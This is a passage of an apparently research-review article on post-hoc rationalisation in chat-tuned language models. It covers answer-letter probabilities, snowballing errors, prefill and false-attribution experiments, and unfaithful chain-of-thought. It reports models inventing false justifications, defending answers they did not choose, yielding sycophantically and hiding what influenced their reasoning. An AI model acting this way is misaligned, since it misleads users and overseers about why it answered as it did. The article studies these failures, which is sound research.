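# Post-hoc rationalisation in chat-tuned language models and the reliability of answer probabilities

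## Answer letters, their probabilities and the explanations that follow

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Researchers often test them with multiple-choice questions. To find out which option a model picks, they can read its reply or look up the probability it assigned to each option letter at the point where the answer was due. Many researchers treat that probability as a measure of what the model believes.

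In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed the chat model DeepSeek-V3 a conversation with two candidate replies and asked which was better. The model wrote "Choice: B" and then explained that Response B "attempts to refocus the conversation on practical steps", while Response A was repetitive and vague. The model wrote this explanation after it had already given the letter, although the explanation reads as if the model had weighed both replies before choosing.

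Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to "A" and then defends A just as confidently. Does it believe A? The answer matters for measuring sycophancy, the tendency of a model to move its answer towards the user's stated view for reasons other than evidence, because one way to measure it is to track how far a letter's probability shifts after the user gives an opinion. It also matters for judging honesty, because calling a statement a lie requires some idea of what the speaker believes.

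### How a model produces a letter

A model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any text x it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, a step that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*:

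p(t | x) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. If a model gives "A" 95% and "B" 5%, the odds are 19 to 1, so the logit of "A" is higher by ln 19, or about 2.9. The gap could reflect knowledge of the subject or merely a habit of answering "A", and the probabilities alone don't show which.

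To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. (At a setting of "temperature zero" it takes the most probable token every time.) The probability of a letter together with its explanation is thus a product:

p(letter, explanation | question) = p(letter | question) × p(explanation | question, letter)

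If a model puts 95% on "A" and the rest on "B", about one reply in twenty will open with "B", and the model will then write its explanation with "B" already in the text. The software never deletes a token, although the model may write a correction later. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Traces of the computation that led to the letter may therefore reach the explanation, but they will not necessarily determine what it says.

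### Raw and renormalised letter probabilities

The letter probability is the probability a model gives to an option label such as "A" at the point where the answer is expected. It comes in two versions. The raw version is the softmax value p(A), in competition with every other token in the vocabulary. The renormalised version counts only the options:

P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + ...)

*PalmX 2025* (2025), a contest on Arabic and Islamic culture, scored models by taking the log-probability of each label and applying a second softmax across the labels. This gives the ratio above, since exp(log p) = p.

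The raw and renormalised probabilities can differ greatly. A model might give "A" 1.9% and "B" 0.1%, and spread the other 98% over words that begin a sentence, such as "The" and "I". Its renormalised probability for "A" would then be 95%. Anyone who sees only that figure cannot tell this model from one that put 95% on "A" before renormalising.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, call this problem misalignment, meaning that the most probable first token is not an option. They also describe a subtler problem, misinterpretation, in which the first token looks like an option but isn't. For example, the first word of "A possible answer could be C" is an article, but it can be mistaken for option A. Their remedy is a prefill, text that an experimenter places at the start of the model's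 reply for the model to continue, such as "The correct option is:". A letter is the natural next token after those words. The drawback is that the model has to answer at a point where it might otherwise have written something else first.

Some evaluators score the full text of each option instead of its letter. They add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which puts long options at a disadvantage because each extra token adds another negative number. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a collection of advanced mathematics questions, corrects for length by normalising the sum, a step that isn't needed when scoring letters.

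### Base models and chat-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with "George W. Bush", then continues with the governor of Florida and what look like fragments of web pages. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3, a chat-tuned model, writes two tidy sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stops.

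Developers turn a base model into a chat model in stages. They first train it on example dialogues, still by next-token prediction, so that it learns to answer questions. Next they collect people's preferences between pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. Many now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

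Next-token prediction penalises a model for giving the wrong probability to a token. Reinforcement learning during chat tuning instead scores the whole reply, and a reply that opens with the right letter gets the same reward whether the letter had a probability of 60% or 99%. It is therefore unclear whether a chat-tuned model's letter probabilities remain calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.

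### Why evaluators like letters

Free text is hard to grade because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, the same idea can be expressed in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent sentences are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids this problem, and measuring the probability of an answer letter takes only one pass through the model, with no reply to generate and no need for a second model or human judge to interpret it. Sampled answers vary from run to run, as Lambert notes, but the probabilities behind them stay fixed apart from small numerical differences. Probabilities also reveal changes that don't alter the top answer, such as a fall from 95% to 70% for "A".

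Scoring a closed list of options also has a historical rationale. Base models often fail to answer in any recognisable format, and *In Case You Missed It* (2024) observes that scoring still extracts meaningful results from them. *Look at the Text* (2024) accepts this rationale for older models but argues that it no longer applies to chat-tuned ones, which can state their choice directly.

Even for base models, the answer letter is an imperfect measure of what the model knows, because it works only if the model has learned to use lettered options. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on the harder part of ARC, a set of science exam questions that nearly all have four options. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with a "cloze" prompt, which has the model complete the question with the text of an answer, but 26.6% with lettered options, about what guessing would give. Mistral-7B scored 50.1%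 with the cloze prompt and 72.4% with lettered options. Some models also show option-order bias, a preference for a label or position regardless of what the option says.

Evaluators have partly moved away from likelihood scoring. According to Lambert, it is now used mostly to evaluate base models, while testers of chat-tuned models usually let the model reason and then extract the letter from its closing sentence. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared likelihood scoring with generated answers and found lower scores under likelihood on every multiple-choice benchmark it tested. The extracted letter is the written answer, meaning the option the full text gives as its answer, whatever its first token was. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in chat-tuned models the written answer often disagrees with the letter probability. Outside testers may have to rely on the written answer, since many companies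 that sell access to their models do not disclose token probabilities.

### What it would take for a model to believe an answer

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but researchers can test a letter probability without settling the dispute if they define "belief" operationally. Here it means an answer that stays the same across wordings, option orders and response formats, and that guides the model's other outputs. Other researchers use similar definitions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes from the philosopher Schwitzgebel the idea that a model believes P if it consistently produces P, or text consistent with P, when asked. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying, looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions. Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter requirement. The model must have an internal representation of truth that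 it uses to work out what to write, and this representation must meet four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

One letter probability is too little to count as a belief by any of these standards, because it is a single reading taken under one wording, one order of options and one format. It might still be a good reading, just as one thermometer can be a good guide to the temperature of a room.

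Is there a temperature to read? The best evidence that there is comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked sixteen questions about the same unknown fact. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a judgement on a five-step scale, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision, some of them framed as bets. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers. For decision j the supposition reads

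log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z, with β_j above zero

so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If the answers were a jumble, no such number could tie them together. With the most capable models it did: z, inferred from one group of answers, ranked the remaining answers correctly at rates of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Weaker models did much worse, and often changed their decisions when the same choice came dressed as a bet.

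For the best models, the stated numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This is encouraging for efforts to measure belief with one question. But the model wrote that number as part of its answer, so the finding does not automatically apply to the probability of a letter. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible, though unproven, that models have degrees of confidence, and they separately doubt that the usual experimental techniques track them. The doubt about technique is enough to criticise letter probabilities, even if models do have degrees of confidence.

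### Explanations before and after the answer

An answer-first reply gives the letter before the explanation, so the written explanation cannot have caused the model to choose that letter. At most, it can describe what produced the letter, and that description may be wrong. A reasoning-first reply gives the reasoning before the letter, so the reasoning may influence the letter, though the model might have chosen the same letter without it.

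*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) collects both kinds of explanation, and its answer-first prompt is a request to explain "why the answer follows from the context". With that wording, a model can fully comply by giving a sound argument for the answer, without revealing how it reached that answer.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, uses race or gender in its recommendations, and justifies them on different grounds. Each justification might be reasonable, but all of them would be unfaithful. Post-hoc rationalisation means giving reasons for an answer that those reasons did not produce. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies the term even to reasoning that precedes the answer, when the conclusion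 was implicitly fixed early on.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which text a teenager had written, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 cited stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model, and its guesses were also the most influenced by the stereotype. The paper concludes that such explanations are plausible text, not a readout of the underlying process. One could draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since DeepSeek V4's explanation may well have been true. If it was, the sessions don't show whether the model had some access to its own workings or gave that explanation because stereotyping is the obvious reason for a wrong guess about someone's age.

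### Invented reasons in people

Psychologists found the same problem in people long before. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, an option-order bias, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general theories of what would plausibly cause them, and are right when the theory happens to fit. They conceded that some people may have denied the effect only to avoid looking foolish. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and on some trials used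 sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Otherwise they explained the choice they had not made in as much detail and with as much confidence as they explained real ones, sometimes citing features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted the original face, so the true choice still influenced some explanations.

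This "choice blindness" extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped the jams and teas that shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Wu tried similar swaps on 50 people who were comparing chatbot replies, and they missed 91% of them. Developers train reward models on this kind of judgement.

A chat model that defends whichever letter begins its reply behaves rather like these participants. This similarity in behaviour does not prove a shared mechanism, and Johansson and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about the mechanism even in people. Only experiments on language models can establish whether, and under what conditions, a model will defend a swapped answer.

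## How chat models justify answers they did not choose

DeepSeek-V3 chose Response B over Response A, which it called repetitive and vague. Wu then falsely told the model that it had preferred A and asked what made A stronger. The model wrote "Choice: A" and called A focused and clear and B a confusing tangent. Such reversals were rare for this model, which detected 99 of 100 false attributions in a pilot. A model can evidently defend a choice it did not make, but how often it does so depends heavily on the set-up.

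### From the letter to the explanation

The software includes the answer letter in the input for every later token, but this does not guarantee that the explanation will support that answer. A model could write "B" and continue "No, on reflection the answer is A".

Chat models seldom argue against an answer they are asked to justify, and the usual explanation is that their training text contains few examples of this. In answer keys, textbooks and forum posts, an explanation that follows an answer almost always supports it, so a model that learns to predict such text learns to do the same. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) offers a version of this explanation as a hypothesis. Chat tuning probably strengthens the tendency, because raters are likely to prefer an explanation that agrees with the answer, though this too is an inference. *Which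 of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), a review of multiple-choice testing, reports that models' explanations can mislead users when they are wrong, and gives tuning on user preferences as the likely cause.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides measurements for the remaining part of the account, that models see few examples of withdrawing an answer. It counts words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in the example dialogues that developers use for chat tuning. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none of these words and an example at the 95th percentile contained one. In two collections written by reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170. These figures overstate the contrast, because the working is much longer and "However" often introduces something other than a correction.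 The counts also do not cover reinforcement learning, where a model that corrects itself in time should earn more reward if a program checks only the final answer.

Tsui then tested 14 open models that do not produce such working. Each model met the same mistake in two places, either in the user's message or at the start of its own reply. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with that answer, it simply stopped there. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

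blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

and found an average of 64.5%. At that level, a model that recovered from 80% of users' errors would recover from about 28% of identical errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76.0%, which is better evidence about the cause than the word counts are, because here Tsui changed the training data and observed the effect.

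However, Tsui had planted these errors. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made on their own when those mistakes were presented as someone else's. So for most natural errors, there is no sign that the model could have corrected them.

### Reasoning written from a known answer

Developers sometimes deliberately have a model write reasoning for an answer it has been given, because they have many questions with verified answers but few with written-out reasoning. They then train other models on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, point out a mismatch. The first model draws its reasoning R from P(R | Q, A), with both the question Q and the answer A in view, but the model trained on that reasoning will later have to draw from P(R | Q), without seeing the answer. An explanation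 that follows an answer letter also comes from P(R | Q, A), so the paper's measurements are also relevant to it.

Peng and colleagues measured the influence of the answer in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question. Trajectory anchoring follows the writing token by token. Let H be the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided about what to write next. Then

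trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

A token contributes one bit if the model has four equally likely options for it without the answer and two with the answer. Probabilistic anchoring measures how much more predictable the answer becomes given the reasoning.

Peng and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring by telling a small Qwen model to reason step by step and withhold the answer until the end. The wording of the reasoning then revealed less of the answer (lexical anchoring fell), but the answer had more influence on what the model wrote (trajectory anchoring rose). They compare this to the difficulty people have in not thinking about something when told not to, though the entropy results don't depend on that comparison. It worked better to have the model first outline abstract steps, such as planning and inference,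 and then write from the outline.

Looking for tell-tale words will therefore miss some of the explanations that a model wrote by starting from the answer. It is less clear how far a single answer letter steers an explanation, because A in these experiments was a complete reference response, which carries far more information than a letter such as "B". Some of the text that models learn from also consists of arguments that other models wrote to fit a given conclusion, which lends some support to the account of where the justifying habit comes from.

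### Snowballing

Zhang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of post-hoc rationalisation in 2023, with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. They chose questions that they expected to be too hard for a model to answer in a single step of computation, and where justifying a wrong answer would require a specific false claim, such as a false factor or a nonexistent flight.

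Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT began 98.4% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 95.7%. ChatGPT's average accuracy was 39.9% and GPT-4's was 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67.4% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.0%. The researchers called this pattern "hallucination snowballing" and concluded that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their opening word, rather than because they lacked the knowledge.

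The correct answer was the same for every question in a set, so a model with the wrong default would fail nearly every time, and the low accuracy is not a general measure of ability. Similarly, the claims put back to the models were all false, so a tendency to answer "no" would have raised the recognition rates. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors about senators and left error rates of at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved claims that it could reject when asked about them separately.

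Those two models are long out of date, but later experiments have found related behaviour. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) gave three small chat models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept the wrong answers that a model contradicted when asked separately about the person's birthplace or profession. They then put each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, to see whether it would withdraw the answer. The highest withdrawal rate was about a quarter. On requests to name a celebrity's child, Olmo2-7B withdrew only 1.5% of its wrong answers.

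Yang and Jia's next experiment suggests that these models did not knowingly defend falsehoods. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate right from wrong answers on unrelated quiz questions. On the new answers, the probe predicted poorly whether an answer was correct but much better whether the model would withdraw it. The models withdrew more than 70% of all answers when Yang and Jia shifted the activations towards "wrong", and almost none when they shifted them towards "right". The models therefore seem to have represented their answers as correct while writing them, whatever they wrote in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia call this internal state a momentary belief. It would not count as a belief under the operational definition, which requires an answer to stay the same across settings.

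In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) adapted the snowballing design to test an intervention. From the replies of GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B to questions about obscure facts, they selected 111 in which the model had stated a wrong fact and built on it. None of these replies contained a self-correction, even though Qwen3.6-27B reasons before it answers. The researchers then replaced the first wrong fact in each reply with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of replies with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When asked each question afresh, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

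What a model writes therefore depends on the fact already in the text, but in these cases there is no sign that the early error suppressed something the model knew. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues, because their models only had to reject a false claim, which is easier than recalling an obscure fact. Also, 72 of the 111 cases came from ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest of the three models.

In long answers, one false claim also tends to follow another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely, even though that model made fewer errors overall. Part of the effect may arise because a model is likely to make several errors in a row on a topic it knows little about. Chakrabarti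 looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Snowballing concerns the models' own answers. To see whether models would also defend a choice they had not made, Wu repeated the exchange that DeepSeek-V3 had failed, using fifteen models and 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose the better reply in a pair and explained why. Wu then attributed the opposite choice to the model, writing "Great, so you preferred Response A" (or B) for the reply it had rejected, and asked for more detail.

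Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. The true choice and the reasons for it were still in the conversation, so a model could catch the error by reading back. Wu therefore ran a second version in which the model's first turn contained only the label of its choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but this was an extreme case. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, fell in one, and stayed near zero in six with or without the reasons.

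DeepSeek-R1 could still read the label, so its own argument for the choice had apparently protected that choice in the original version. A bare letter directly steers the text that follows, but it does not always commit a model to defending it, since a single sentence from the user can be enough to override it.

Wu also reports that models accepted false attributions more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu measured strength indirectly, counting a preference as strong if it matched the choice of the human raters who had labelled the pair. Such a match may reflect how clear-cut the pair was rather than how firmly the model preferred one reply.

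In another condition, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4% (Wu excluded the other two because of a coding error). Models that almost always corrected a false record of their choice therefore usually changed the choice when the user disagreed. This contrast matters for sycophancy scores, but changing the choice was not always a fault. Wu's human participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs, so many of the choices were close, and another person's opinion is some reason to reconsider a close choice.

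### Inserting an answer against a stable preference

Wu's experiment kept a record of the model's real choice, but a prefill leaves no such record because the experimenter's text takes the place of the model's own answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefills to argue against preferences they had first shown to be stable.

They began with 1,527 low-stakes questions of the "tea or coffee?" kind and wrote seven paraphrases of each, all worded to require a single choice. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. This is a demanding test of whether choices are stable across wordings, but a weaker test of whether they are stable across option orders, because the instructions for writing paraphrases did not ask for the options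 to be swapped and the worked examples always kept "coffee" before "tea". Some of the remaining preferences may therefore be option-order bias.

The researchers then inserted text in favour of the option that the model had not chosen. They did this in three ways:

- They wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning and broke it off in mid-sentence. For closed models that did not allow this, they imitated such reasoning in the visible reply.
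- They wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer, again broken off in mid-sentence.
- They invented a complete earlier reply, then had the user ask for one final answer.

Wang and colleagues scored detection and resistance separately. A model detected the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it answered that some of the text was not its own. It resisted if its final position differed from that of the inserted text, whether or not it identified anything as foreign.

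Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases. The published results imply that it resisted an invented earlier reply in about a third of cases and an inserted opening in at most about a fifth. Of the three, the inserted opening is most like an answer letter at the start of a reply, and with it the model usually argued for the option it had been given. In 28% of those cases it followed the inserted text and then, when asked, said it had not written it. With inserted reasoning, it returned to its own preference without reporting any tampering in 25% of cases. It never flagged its own text as inserted.

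Wang and colleagues tested whether models returned to their preferred option because of the preference itself or because they drift away from any inserted text. For comparison, they also inserted text that argued for the option the model already preferred. The odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would depart from the text were about 32 times higher when the text opposed its preference, and in the other seven models they were at least 6.5 times higher. Rewriting the inserted text in another model's style made the Claude models much more likely to flag it, but hardly affected whether they followed it.

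Models therefore do not always justify an answer they did not choose. A model with a stable preference can return to it, most often when it still has reasoning to do or a second turn in which to answer. This happens less in some models, such as Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, which almost never detected the insertions and mostly accepted them.

### Favourite animals

A model can defend an answer that depends on its setting even when nobody has inserted anything. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in new conversations. They answered "octopus" 37 times out of 40. He then started twelve new conversations by asking for their second-favourite animal, and they answered "octopus" in eleven. When he then asked for their favourite, they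 named a crow, a raven or the crow family in eight of the twelve.

In the ten conversations where the octopus had come second, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen it if he had asked for its favourite animal at the start. Every model answered no or probably not. He also asked how often the model would name the octopus as its favourite. ChatGPT and Grok put the figure at or near 0%, and the highest estimate from any model was 30%. Grok called the crow its "genuine, consistent #1". When the topic was ice cream, ChatGPT and Grok made the same mistake about mint chocolate chip.

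The test is small, and models in general do not answer as uniformly as in the first result. In *AI loves octopuses*, Harrington asked 22 models the same question 113 times each, and 37% of the 2,486 replies were "octopus". An estimate of 0% is still far from that average, though 30% would be fairly close.

Schwitzgebel considers an objection from the philosophy of mind that "you" might refer to the conversation, so that asking about second place first creates a speaker who really does like crows best. He replies that an accurate speaker of that kind should have said that a different question order would have created another speaker, who preferred octopuses. None of the models said this. Whatever "you" refers to, the models' accounts of their own preferences followed from the answers already in the conversation and were a bad guide to what they would have answered in another one.

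### The forced-letter test

These experiments show when a model will defend an answer it did not choose or would not have chosen in another setting. They do not measure how much a reader can learn about a model's choice from its explanation. A forced-letter test would measure this directly.

The experimenter first records which letter the model gives freely, across several option orders. For each question, the experimenter then starts one reply with "A" and another with "B", and lets the model explain both. Both letters must be inserted in the same way, or a difference in style could reveal which one was forced. If the model withdraws a forced letter, the experimenter counts the withdrawal separately, because it reveals something about the model's preference. Judges who do not know which letter the model gave freely then read the remaining pairs of explanations and try to pick the one that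 goes with that letter.

Judges could identify the model's choice without learning anything about it from the explanation. Models often choose the correct answer, so a judge who knows chemistry could simply pick the defence of the correct option. False claims would also help judges, because a model defending "not prime" for a prime number has to invent a factor, which anyone with a calculator can check. Preference questions like those of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem. Alternatively, the experimenter can have a second group of judges guess from the question and options alone, and count only how much the first group improves on the second group's score.

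The result has a simple interpretation in terms of odds:

odds that the model prefers A, after reading = odds before reading × p(these explanations | it prefers A) / p(these explanations | it prefers B)

Suppose a reader thinks it 70% likely that the model prefers A. If judges can do no better than chance at telling from the explanations which answer the model prefers, the explanations give them no usable evidence, and the figure stays at 70% however persuasive the defence of A is. If judges are right 75% of the time whichever letter the model prefers, a verdict for A triples the odds from 7:3 to 7:1, and the figure rises to 87.5%.

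In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against two options, the correct one and a wrong one, for each of 100 common-sense questions. People then rated how plausible each option was on a five-point scale. An argument for a wrong option raised its average rating by almost half a point. An argument for a correct option lowered its average rating by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. When seventeen language models rated the same options, supporting arguments raised the average ratings of both correct and wrong options.

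GPT-4o could write effective arguments for wrong answers, but people still rated the correct options about a point higher when both had a supporting argument. The raters were judging the options and were not asked which one GPT-4o itself would have picked. GPT-4o was also following an explicit instruction to argue a side, whereas a model in a forced-letter test continues a reply that appears to be its own. The prompts in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also instruct a model to rewrite an explanation to support another option while keeping its style and structure. Pairs made this way would be unsuitable for the test, because the instruction makes the two explanations alike, which favours a tie.

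A tie would show that the explanation is no evidence for the answer letter, at least for judges of that kind. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues, in general terms, that a plausible rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, but not where the decision came from. A tie on only 40 pairs would mean little, because by the calculation that Wang and colleagues used to set their minimum number of questions, it takes 327 trials to have a 95% chance of telling a true rate of 60% from guessing.

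A tie would not show that the model has no preference, either. A good debater can argue both sides of a motion equally well and still hold a view on it. A model's preference could show in how often it gives each letter when free to choose, in which forced letters it withdraws, or in its internal activations. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), earlier work has already established that models encode answers in their activations before writing them. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice in all seven wordings of 652 questions, but when Wang and colleagues began its answer with the opposite choice, it usually argued for that choice instead.

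## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the inserted choice came before the argument and could steer it. If the model instead writes its reasoning before its answer, as a chain of thought, the text contains no answer for it to defend while it reasons. However, the reasoning could still be a post-hoc rationalisation, because the model computes activations for the whole question before it writes a word, and these may already favour one option.

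### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration of post-hoc rationalisation in 2023. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes and extends their work. Turpin's team placed worked examples before a multiple-choice question and arranged the options so that the right answer to every example was "(A)". Models then tended to write reasoning that justified "(A)" on the new question too. In another version, the user suggested an answer, and the models' reasoning shifted to favour it. The models' explanations did not mention either influence.

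Chua and colleagues, who included Turpin, tested nine influences on GPT-3.5-Turbo. For one of them, they put a black square beside the correct option in each example and beside a wrong option in the real question. They always pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and for most of the influences they measured

biased reasoning rate = share choosing that wrong answer with the influence − share choosing it without

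The rate was 23 percentage points for a user's suggestion and 52 for the black squares. The researchers also read 1,040 responses that had followed an influence, some from retrained versions of the model. For seven of the nine influences, no response mentioned the influence. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion 4% of the time.

The resulting arguments can look sound. When the prompt favoured neither option, GPT-3.5 generated the argument that oil spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured B, it generated the argument that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. Someone who read only the second argument would have no reason to suspect that the prompt had influenced it.

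GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones disclose more about what influenced them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment by Yüksel and colleagues in which twelve reasoning models acknowledged the influence 87.5% of the time in their working, but only 28.6% of the time in their replies to the user.

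Reasoning that leaves out an influence can still affect the answer. For example, a hint might lead the model to write an argument that then produces the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and applies a second test to responses that don't mention one. The test replaces all of the reasoning with three dots and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

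### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

That test is a variant of one by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a chat-tuned model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. They cut each piece off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at each cut. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the reasoning had not changed it.

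The "area over the curve" is roughly the share of answers that differed from the one given after the full reasoning, averaged over the points where the reasoning was cut short. It was 0.44 for algebra problems, 0.26 for logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, and 0.02 for easy science questions. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% of the time on algebra.

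In a second experiment, the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. On this question the answer clearly depended on the reasoning. Across the eight sets, planted mistakes changed answers most on algebra and least on easy science, as cutting the reasoning short had in the first experiment.

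Reasoning that changes the answer does not necessarily improve it. The logic questions ranked second of the eight sets in how much answers depended on reasoning, yet reasoning raised accuracy on them only from 42% to 43%. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, answers depended least on reasoning for larger models and easier sums. Models seem to depend less on reasoning when a question is easy enough for them to answer without it.

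Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the conclusion was already inevitable, but note that such reasoning may still be faithful. For example, a model might recognise at once that a sentence about medieval knights and telephones is absurd, then correctly explain that telephones came later. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that most answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning were on questions where the model had a strong prior belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is misleading.

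### Opposite questions and the same answer

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint or a mistake. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The correct answer to exactly one question in each pair is "yes", so a model that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself.

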